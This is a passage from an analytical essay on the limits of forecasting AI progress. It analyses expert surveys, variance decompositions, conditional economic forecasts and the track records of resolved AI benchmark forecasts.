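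Other answers from the main sample suggest that inconsistency could be large. Each researcher also forecast a few milestones, such as an AI system writing a bestselling novel. Someone who generally expects fast progress should give early dates for both the milestones and human-level AI, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. Random error in the answers would weaken any such correlation. But respondents may have believed that progress on particular tasks is little help in predicting when machines will be able to do almost everything.

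### Vote shares reported as probabilities

Sometimes the error occurs after the experts have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at that date, as the best match for what had happened. The average forecast was 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported these expected shares of the panel as the probability of each scenario.

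According to the forum post, a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose slow progress will answer 30% whether she is almost certain of that share or thinks it only slightly more likely than not.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The post gives much of the credit for the correction to titotal, who later published a full account of the error.

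Before the correction, one of the report's authors had replied to the post in a personal capacity. The author defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a group's later judgement is an accepted way to settle a question with no objective answer. The author also played down the importance of the scenarios, since ordinary forecasting questions make up the vast majority of LEAP's surveys.

The first defence works under certain conditions. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the whole panel will agree about whatever happens. The share choosing rapid progress will then be either 100% or zero, so the average share she expects is 23%, the same as her probability. But if she reports the most likely share instead of the average, she will say zero. Suppose instead she is sure that the panel will split 28%, 49% and 23%, with moderate progress getting the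 most votes. An analyst who read her answer as a set of probabilities would think she was very uncertain about which option would get the most votes, and would set the ceiling too low.

The second defence matters more here, because the 51% share for disagreement in LEAP's forecasts excludes these scenarios.

The post also criticises the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and there is no option for little or no progress. That could lead panellists to treat substantial progress as the minimum. The report's author replied that panellists could still choose "slow" as the best match for anything slower, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Two panellists could therefore agree about the next five years and still give different answers, because they disagree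 about what AI can do today.

### The choice of curve and average

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers to get a full probability distribution, and then averages the curves. Adamczewski reanalyzed the same answers from the 2023 survey with other methods, and the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only: gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
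| Occupations only: gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's reconstruction gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Very little of the 26-year difference comes from the gamma curves fitted to respondents' answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly. This hardly changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

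That result is reassuring about the headline date but less so about the variance, which depends heavily on the tails. The curve that turned 90% into 99.98% removed nearly all of the respondent's doubt about the distant future. If many curves had this effect, an analyst would underestimate the experts' own uncertainty and set the ceiling too high.

The method of averaging matters more. AI Impacts takes the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year. For early years, most respondents give a very low probability and a few give a high one, which pulls the mean above the median. For late years, a few low probabilities pull the mean below the median. A forecast based on the median therefore reaches 20% later and 80% earlier than one based on the mean, so it looks more certain. Averaging years instead of probabilities does not work, because a few enormous answers dominate the result. For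 occupations, the mean number of years until a 50% chance was about 784,000.

A narrower combined forecast does not mean that AI is more predictable. The median of experts' forecasts discards much of their disagreement, so its spread can't be split into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among experts, as LEAP's pooled variance can.

Combining the two questions also has a large effect, because the answers about occupations are so much later. Adamczewski is generally more confident in the changes that affect the result less. He is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, moderately confident in combining the questions, and has very low confidence in using the median. 2073 is therefore no more authoritative than 2047, and the gap between them roughly measures how much the analyst's choices matter.

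### Bias, information and noise

The BIN model, by Ville Satopää and co-authors, separates errors of this kind from a lack of knowledge by dividing forecast error into bias, lack of information and noise. Bias is a tendency to miss in the same direction over many questions. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgement that varies with the outcome. Noise is the part that varies for unrelated reasons, such as her mood or the wording of the question.

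Satopää and co-authors designed the model for events that either happen or don't, but a simpler version for numerical forecasts shows the idea. Let the outcome have a variance of 1, and let i be the share of it that the forecaster's evidence can explain. If she uses that evidence correctly except for a constant bias b and independent noise with variance n, then

average squared error = b² + (1 − i) + n

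The middle term is the irreducible error for someone with her evidence, so her ceiling is i. Suppose i is 0.5, b is 0.3 and n is 0.2. Her average squared error is 0.09 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.79, so her R-squared is 21%, below her ceiling of 50%. Averaging many forecasters with the same evidence and the same bias would remove the noise and raise the R-squared to 41%. Reaching 50% would also require correcting the bias.

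Estimating all three parts requires many questions with known outcomes. Until the outcomes are known, noise and private information look alike because both make experts disagree. Asking the same experts the same questions again can identify some of the noise earlier.

### Correcting LEAP's split for inconsistency

Set the pooled variance of LEAP's forecasts to 1, with 0.49 from the experts' own uncertainty and 0.51 from disagreement. Now suppose the institute repeats its questions after two weeks, and each expert's two answers differ with a variance of 0.20. Half of that, 0.10, is the inconsistency in a single answer. Removing it from both the disagreement and the total gives

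(0.51 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.41 / 0.90 = 46%

The share from own uncertainty rises from 49% to 54%, even though no expert has become less sure.

An inconsistency of just 0.02 would explain why LEAP's measured disagreement is larger than the experts' own uncertainty. With the full correction of 0.10, the irreducible error could be at most 0.49 − 0.41 = 0.08, or about 9% of the corrected variance.

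This does not mean that AI progress is almost entirely predictable. In the earlier example with private clues, a disagreement share of 46% would require each expert to explain about 84% of the variance in outcomes on her own, which is hard to believe. If each expert explained a more modest 50%, the true disagreement would be about 0.245, and more than half of what LEAP measured would be error. If inconsistency is much smaller than that, most of the rest must come from overconfidence or conflicting assumptions.

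Asking the same experts again after two weeks may also miss part of the error. Experts who remember their first answers may repeat them, which hides some of the inconsistency. Lasting misunderstandings don't show up because an expert who reads "feasible" as "in widespread use" will give the same late date both times. To detect such misunderstandings, the institute would have to give randomly chosen experts a different wording, as AI Impacts did with tasks and occupations.

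## Conditional forecasts and the economic effects of AI

An expert's range shows how uncertain she is about an outcome, but not which missing facts make her uncertain. Researchers can find out by asking for conditional forecasts, which are what she would predict if she knew that some event X would happen and what she would predict if she knew that it would not. Her answers imply how much less uncertain she would be if she learned whether X will happen. Conditional forecasts can also show how much a better forecast of AI capabilities would help in predicting AI's economic effects.

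### How much one fact would settle

Suppose an expert gives an event a 30% chance. She thinks X has a 40% chance, and that the event's probability is 60% if X happens and 10% if it doesn't. These forecasts are consistent, because

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

An event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so she starts with 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If X happens, the variance becomes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and if it doesn't, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.15. Knowing whether X happens would remove 0.06 on average, or 29% of the original variance. If her probabilities are right, anyone who knew this in addition to what she knows could explain that 29%.

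The figure is an average over both outcomes. If X happens, she ends up less certain than she began, because 60% is closer to 50% than 30% is.

The 0.06 is also the average squared change in her forecast, which rises by 30 points with a probability of 40% and falls by 20 points with a probability of 60%:

0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06

An analyst can therefore test such claims by recording how far forecasts actually move when facts come in and averaging the squared changes over many questions. One question is not enough, because only one of its two possible results occurs.

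*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind on 293 questions from a prediction market, where prices serve as probabilities. For each question, eight AI models proposed a smaller question that should be answered within a given 30-day window. The paper then measured how far the market price moved around the time of the answer. It used entropy instead of variance, and the two measures give similar but not identical results (X in the example removes 24% of the entropy). An event with even odds has an entropy of one bit. Price movements around the answers to the best model's questions averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 at randomly chosen times. The largest movement in each window averaged 0.129 bits, although some of that was noise or unforeseeable news.

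Small changes in a question's wording made a large difference to its score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question, whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, scored 0.135 bits. Another model's question, whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged, scored only 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days after the arrests, when the price had already moved. A low score for one X is therefore weak evidence that an outcome is unpredictable, since a slightly different X might reduce the uncertainty much more.

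### Economic forecasts under three scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used conditional forecasts to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of invited experts completed it. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for uneven response rates.

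Participants forecast the US economy taking everything into account, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. LEAP uses the same three scenarios. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not businesses have adopted it.

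The average economist gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table gives the economists' median forecasts.

| | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

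The growth figures are averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Growth over the five years to 2025 was 2.4%, so the economists' overall forecast is close to the recent rate. The people from AI companies and policy institutes expected higher growth if AI progress is rapid, with a median forecast of 5.3% by 2050.

The share of adults working or looking for work was 62% in February 2026. The economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and to 55% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute this difference of about 10 million people to AI. They add that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The same caution applies to any conditional forecast.

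Many economists explained their modest growth forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suspect that some participants may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

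LEAP's analysts divided the pooled variance into own uncertainty and disagreement. Karger and colleagues divide it by scenario as well. Let Y be the outcome, let R be 1 if progress is rapid and 0 if it is slow or moderate, and let I be an economist picked at random. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|R,I)] + E[Var(E[Y|R,I] | R)] + Var(E[Y|R])

E[Var(Y|R,I)] is the uncertainty an economist would still have if she knew the scenario. E[Var(E[Y|R,I] | R)] is the disagreement among economists who assume the same scenario. Var(E[Y|R]) comes from the gap between the average forecasts for the two scenarios.

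The variance due to the gap between economic forecasts with and without rapid AI progress comes partly from each economist's own uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid and partly from disagreement among economists. Let d be the gap, p the probability that one economist gives to rapid progress, and q the average of those probabilities. The variance is then d²q(1 − q), of which d²Var(p) comes from disagreement. Disagreement about AI progress therefore adds much to the variance only if the economists' probabilities are far apart and rapid progress would make a large difference to the economy.

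Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if not. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if not. The scenarios account for 89% of the variance in this example. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress contributes 11% of the total, and disagreement about its effects contributes only 3%.

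The real economists' answers gave nearly the opposite result.

| Outcome | Own uncertainty, scenario known | Disagreement, scenario known | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
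| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 73.7% | 25.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

In forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's economic effects contributes more than 50 times as much variance as disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The other groups' answers showed the same pattern. Cunningham concluded in 2025 that people who disagree about the economic future disagree mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against that conclusion.

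The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This has little effect on their growth forecasts because the average growth forecast under rapid progress is only about one percentage point higher than under slow or moderate progress. In the invented example, that gap was more than five points.

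The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Participants gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for rapid progress, so Karger and colleagues had to infer a combined distribution for slow and moderate progress. (They dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the outcome, because the inferred variance was negative.) An economist who thinks slow progress is more likely will have a lower combined forecast than one who thinks moderate progress is more likely, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. The error is probably small, because the median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60% therefore lowers expected growth by about 0.26 percentage points. A spread of that size would account for about 2 percentage points of the 16%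 of total variance in the table.

Economists who assume the same scenario may also have different kinds of AI in mind. Each scenario combines cognitive progress with progress in robotics, and an economist might expect much more of one than the other. Karger and colleagues accept that this could inflate the disagreement about economic effects. They think it did so only slightly, because most participants who departed from the scenario descriptions assumed the same thing, faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics.

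Timing may be a bigger problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts for 2030 cover 2025 to 2029, before most of those abilities would have had time to affect the economy. The forecasts for 2050 depend on what happens to AI in the 20 years after the scenarios end, which the scenarios don't specify. Some of the uncertainty that the table attributes to economic effects could therefore be uncertainty about later AI progress.

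### What a perfect capability forecast would leave open

In the pooled distribution, knowing whether AI progress will be rapid would remove 5% of the variance in growth for 2030, reducing the standard deviation only from 1.49 to 1.46 points. Knowing which of the three scenarios will occur would remove between 8% and 9% of the variance, based on the economists' median forecasts and average probabilities.

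Each economist may expect to learn more from knowing the scenario than the pooled figure implies. If half of them thought rapid progress would raise growth by two points and half thought it would lower growth by two, the average forecast would be the same in every scenario, so the pooled figure would be zero. Yet every economist would change their forecast a great deal on learning the scenario. The decomposition gives an upper limit on how much uncertainty this knowledge can remove. Once economists know whether progress will be rapid, their remaining uncertainty is on average 79% of the pooled variance, so knowing this can remove at most 21%. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the limit is 43%.

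The economists' own beliefs imply that knowing which scenario would occur would leave most of their uncertainty about growth unresolved. Learning that progress would be rapid would make them less certain about growth, because the standard deviation is 1.98 points in the rapid scenario and 1.36 in the other two combined. The answers of the economists on the LEAP panel are consistent with this. In February 2026 their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice that in the main survey, yet Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two samples' economic forecasts. With a one-point gap in growth between the scenarios, raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points adds only 0.1 points to expected growth.

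All of these percentages describe beliefs rather than outcomes. The 5% is low because economists expect rapid AI progress to have modest effects, and they could be wrong. If rapid progress would in fact raise growth by five percentage points, and the uncertainty within each scenario stayed the same, knowing whether progress would be rapid would remove about 59% of the variance. We can't tell from the survey which figure is closer to the truth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people who expect the most extreme progress. Every group's median forecast was far below the yearly growth of about 30% that some researchers have discussed.

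### Would faster AI research change society?

A much smaller survey found a similar gap between forecasts of AI progress and forecasts of its effects. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters whether automated research could triple the pace of AI progress. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, if computing power doubles and algorithms need half as much of it, effective compute quadruples. To meet the survey's threshold, effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

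The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants then assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, and the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that AI performance at this level would resolve most of the disagreement.

People can agree more after seeing evidence and still be almost as uncertain as before. Suppose one consistent person held the superforecasters' median forecasts, which are 8% overall and 18% if the research result occurs. She could give the result at most a 44% chance, because 44% of 18% is already 8%. Even at 44%, learning whether the result occurred would reduce her variance by only 11%. The same calculation for the experts gives less than 1%. These figures are rough, because a group's medians need not be consistent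 with one another.

Both groups agreed that they would learn little from AI beating people on research tasks lasting a day, because many of them already expected it by 2027, and seeing an almost certain event happen can't change a forecast much.

The groups still disagreed widely about the effects. They forecast four extreme events, including sudden changes in world energy use, such as halving or doubling within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for all four events, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but did not close the gap. Most experts took the acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it had arrived, and doubted that it would have such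 effects because of physical obstacles and human intervention. So the groups still disagreed partly about capabilities, even though they were assuming the same acceleration.

METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small, the experts were not typical of AI researchers, and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, which makes the medians fragile.

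### How much near-term evidence would settle a dispute about risk

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. After eight weeks of reading and debate in spring 2023, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

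The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts the most, and focused on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of opponents expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5% of their disagreement.

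The institute gives examples of crux strength that help explain why the expected effect was so small. A worried participant starts at 25%. Her crux has a 20% chance of happening, and she would move to 6.2% if it did and 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic starts at 1%. His crux also has a 20% chance, and he would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Now suppose that both had named the same event. If it happened, the gap between them would fall from 24 points to about 3. If it didn't, the gap would grow to about 29. The average is

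0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 = 24.0

so they would expect no convergence at all. This holds for any two people who give a crux the same probability, provided that neither result would reverse which of them is more worried. To expect convergence, they must disagree about what the evidence will be.

The examples also show that the choice of measure matters for rare events. The worried participant's crux removes 4.7% of her variance and 5% of her entropy, while the sceptic's removes 1.4% and 9%. Variance measures absolute changes, and a rise from 1% to 3.37% is small in absolute terms even though it more than triples the risk. An analyst could therefore call the sceptic's crux nearly useless based on variance or fairly informative based on entropy.

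The 5% refers to one question considered alone. Several cruxes together might settle more, but the institute didn't know how closely their answers would be related. The participants may also have missed better cruxes.

The disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group did not seem to depend strongly on progress in many AI capabilities or on the near-term economic effects of AI. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. The groups differed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond.

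### Asking about an ideal forecaster

In the limiting case, X is the forecast of an ideal forecaster, who knows everything in today's information set and draws the best possible conclusions from it. An expert would list the probabilities the ideal forecaster might give and say how likely she thinks each one is.

Suppose the expert gives an event a 30% chance and thinks the ideal forecaster is equally likely to say 50% or 10%. These two forecasts must average 30%, because otherwise she would have a reason to change her own. Their variance is 0.04, which is 19% of the event's variance of 0.21. By her estimate, better use of today's information could remove 19% of the variance, and the remaining 81% is irreducible.

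No published survey of AI experts appears to measure how much of their uncertainty they think a better forecaster could avoid. Surveys usually cover outcomes and dates. In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

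Scoring the question would be difficult because no one can observe the ideal forecaster's answer. One could compare experts' answers with the best accuracy anyone achieves. Suppose an expert says that the best possible average Brier score on a set of 100 questions is 0.15. If a forecaster scores 0.10 on them, and luck can't explain it, the expert was wrong. But if the expert had said 0.02 and nobody came close, she could still be right, because there might be a better method that nobody found. Under a rule that penalised only claims proved wrong, experts would do best by saying that AI progress is almost perfectly predictable.

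A panel could instead vote in 2030 on how predictable the previous five years had been. Experts would then be forecasting their colleagues' opinions, which hindsight might distort. The survey would also have to specify whether experts should give an expected share of votes or a probability, to avoid the confusion over LEAP's scenarios.

A more practical approach is to replace the ideal forecaster with a real team. Experts would forecast 50 events, then predict how far a team of superforecasters would move from those forecasts after a month with all the public evidence. If the team was calibrated and had taken full account of the experts' forecasts, the average squared change would estimate how much variance the team had removed, which is a lower bound on what an ideal forecaster could remove. Researchers could score the experts' predictions against that average.

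Even with a good scoring rule, experts may have no basis for an answer. They learn about their forecasting ability from their errors, but they can't tell from an error whether better reasoning would have prevented it. An expert also can't tell whether her colleagues know anything she doesn't, so her answer might reflect little more than her general faith in forecasting. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the real team improved most on the questions where experts had said there was the most room for improvement.

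## What resolved forecasts show about the limit

Enough forecasts of AI progress now have known outcomes to test the upper limits on predictability that analysts infer from surveys and trends, although only accurate forecasts can establish a useful lower bound on it. Track records range from nearly perfect to very poor, and most of the large errors came from expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

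### The same milestones in 2016 and 2022

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. It repeated the questions in 2022 with a mostly new group. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared both sets of forecasts with what had happened since. By his count, the 2016 group's median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and only one outcome fell outside the group's 90% intervals. The researchers expected AI to manage the history essay in 2023, and Alexander says it did.

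The 2022 group did much worse. AI reached nine of the milestones, all sooner than the median forecast and eight outside the 90% interval. AI had already reached some of the nine before the survey. For example, it had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the group expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey, though the group had expected them to take four to ten years. The expected order of the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

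Alexander suspects that respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a problem's difficulty, whatever the year. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later, half the time that had passed. Someone who always says that a fairly hard problem is seven years away will be right if asked seven years before AI solves it, but six years off if asked one year before. The 2016 group's success may therefore be partly luck, which weakens it as evidence of predictability. Alexander also admits that deciding when AI reached a milestone is subjective.

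### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

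Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. Three used the benchmarks MATH, MMLU (which covers many academic subjects) and QuALITY (which tests the understanding of long texts). The fourth was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the average probabilities that each group assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

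| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the participants weren't pessimistic about all technology.

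Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. This comparison provides little evidence about AI in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

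### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey did much better at predicting benchmark scores about a year ahead. The table gives their median forecasts for the best scores by the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports them. The starting scores include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
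|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts had a typical error of about 12 points. Assuming no progress would have given a typical error of 35 points, so the forecasts' squared error was 88% lower. It was only 50% lower than the squared error of someone who knew in advance that the four scores would rise by an average of 30 points and forecast that gain for each. Four scores are too few for a reliable estimate, but they again show how much the apparent predictability depends on the reference distribution.

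The 20-point miss on Cybench partly reflected respondents' expectations about what companies would report, not just what AI could do. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found that many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest that their models could help hackers. Others called the benchmark hard without extending its past trend.

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of this miss was avoidable, because the survey gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI that was already several months old. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22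 billion from the newer figure. On a logarithmic scale, the old number accounts for about half of the miss. The rest is because revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than the forecasters expected.

They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But three questions with the same answer are weak evidence about skill, because a forecaster who had assumed that AI would become more dangerous in every respect would have scored well.

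### The expert panel's first outcomes

In 2025, LEAP's experts forecast that the best score on the easier tiers of FrontierMath would reach 31% by the end of the year. Epoch AI reported a best score of 40.7%, almost 10 points higher. That was just inside the typical expert's range of 23% to 41%, but at least three-quarters of the experts had given a lower median forecast.

This outcome is a small test of the ceiling inferred from the panel's ranges. If the experts were calibrated and their distributions were normal, subtracting their disagreement from their own uncertainty gives a typical error of about 11 points for the average forecast, which is close to the actual miss. One outcome can't show that the experts were calibrated, but this one gives no reason to reject the ceiling.

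The experts' forecasts for later years may be less accurate. They expected a score of 75% on the easier tiers by 2030, and GPT-6 Astra has already scored nearly 100% on the hardest tier. However, Astra was tested on the corrected version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, while the experts were forecasting scores on the faulty original.

An AI model reached the panel's 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, within weeks of the survey closing. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 33%.

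The set had only 15 hard problems, so what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks may partly reflect luck. A score of 14% means solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model does so rises with the number of models tested. According to a note on the institute's page, the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those already solved by at least one model.

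In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest task horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

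These forecasts aren't resolved yet because the year isn't over. The experts' median implied that the 80% horizon would double about every 216 days. Even at the slowest of METR's rates for the 50% horizon, a doubling every 196 days, it would reach 3.7 hours, and at METR's rate since 2023 it would reach 5.8 hours. If the 80% horizon grows at a similar pace, the experts will again have predicted too little progress.

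### Why many misses may count as one

Forecasters have underestimated AI on mathematics, reading, cybersecurity, computer use and programming. These errors may not be independent, because the same advance can raise all the scores at once. Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld are correlated with those on the other benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. If so, anyone who misjudges the general pace of AI will miss on every benchmark in the same direction.

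The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. Suppose that each probability in the table is the chance of progress at least as fast as what occurred. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would give all four together a chance of

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. A result that unlikely would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were badly calibrated. Now suppose instead that a single cause, the general pace of AI, decided all four, so that any pace fast enough for Olympiad gold would also have produced the three benchmark scores. The chance of all four is then simply the chance of the gold medal, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That still counts against the superforecasters, but calibrated forecasters would occasionally have such bad luck.

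The experts' advantage also shrinks if the four results had a single cause. Their forecasts then made the results less than 4 times as likely as the superforecasters' did, compared with about 65 times if the outcomes were independent.

Shared causes also weaken estimates of the predictability ceiling based on successful forecasts. Suppose that forecasting errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. The average squared error on n questions is then about as informative as the average on

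n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

independent questions. Suppose that forecasters achieve an R-squared of 80% on 20 questions, and that the variance of the outcomes is known. The table gives the lowest long-run R-squared consistent with that record at 95% confidence. The ceiling must be at least as high.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent questions | Lower bound on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
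| 0 | 20 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | none |

At correlations of 0.5 and above, the forecasters could have done this well by luck even if their forecasts were normally no better than naming the average. Adding more benchmarks would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.7 even an unlimited number of questions would provide only as much information as about two independent ones. To learn how predictable the general pace of AI is, researchers need forecasts from several separate periods. The AI Impacts surveys show how different the results from two periods can be.

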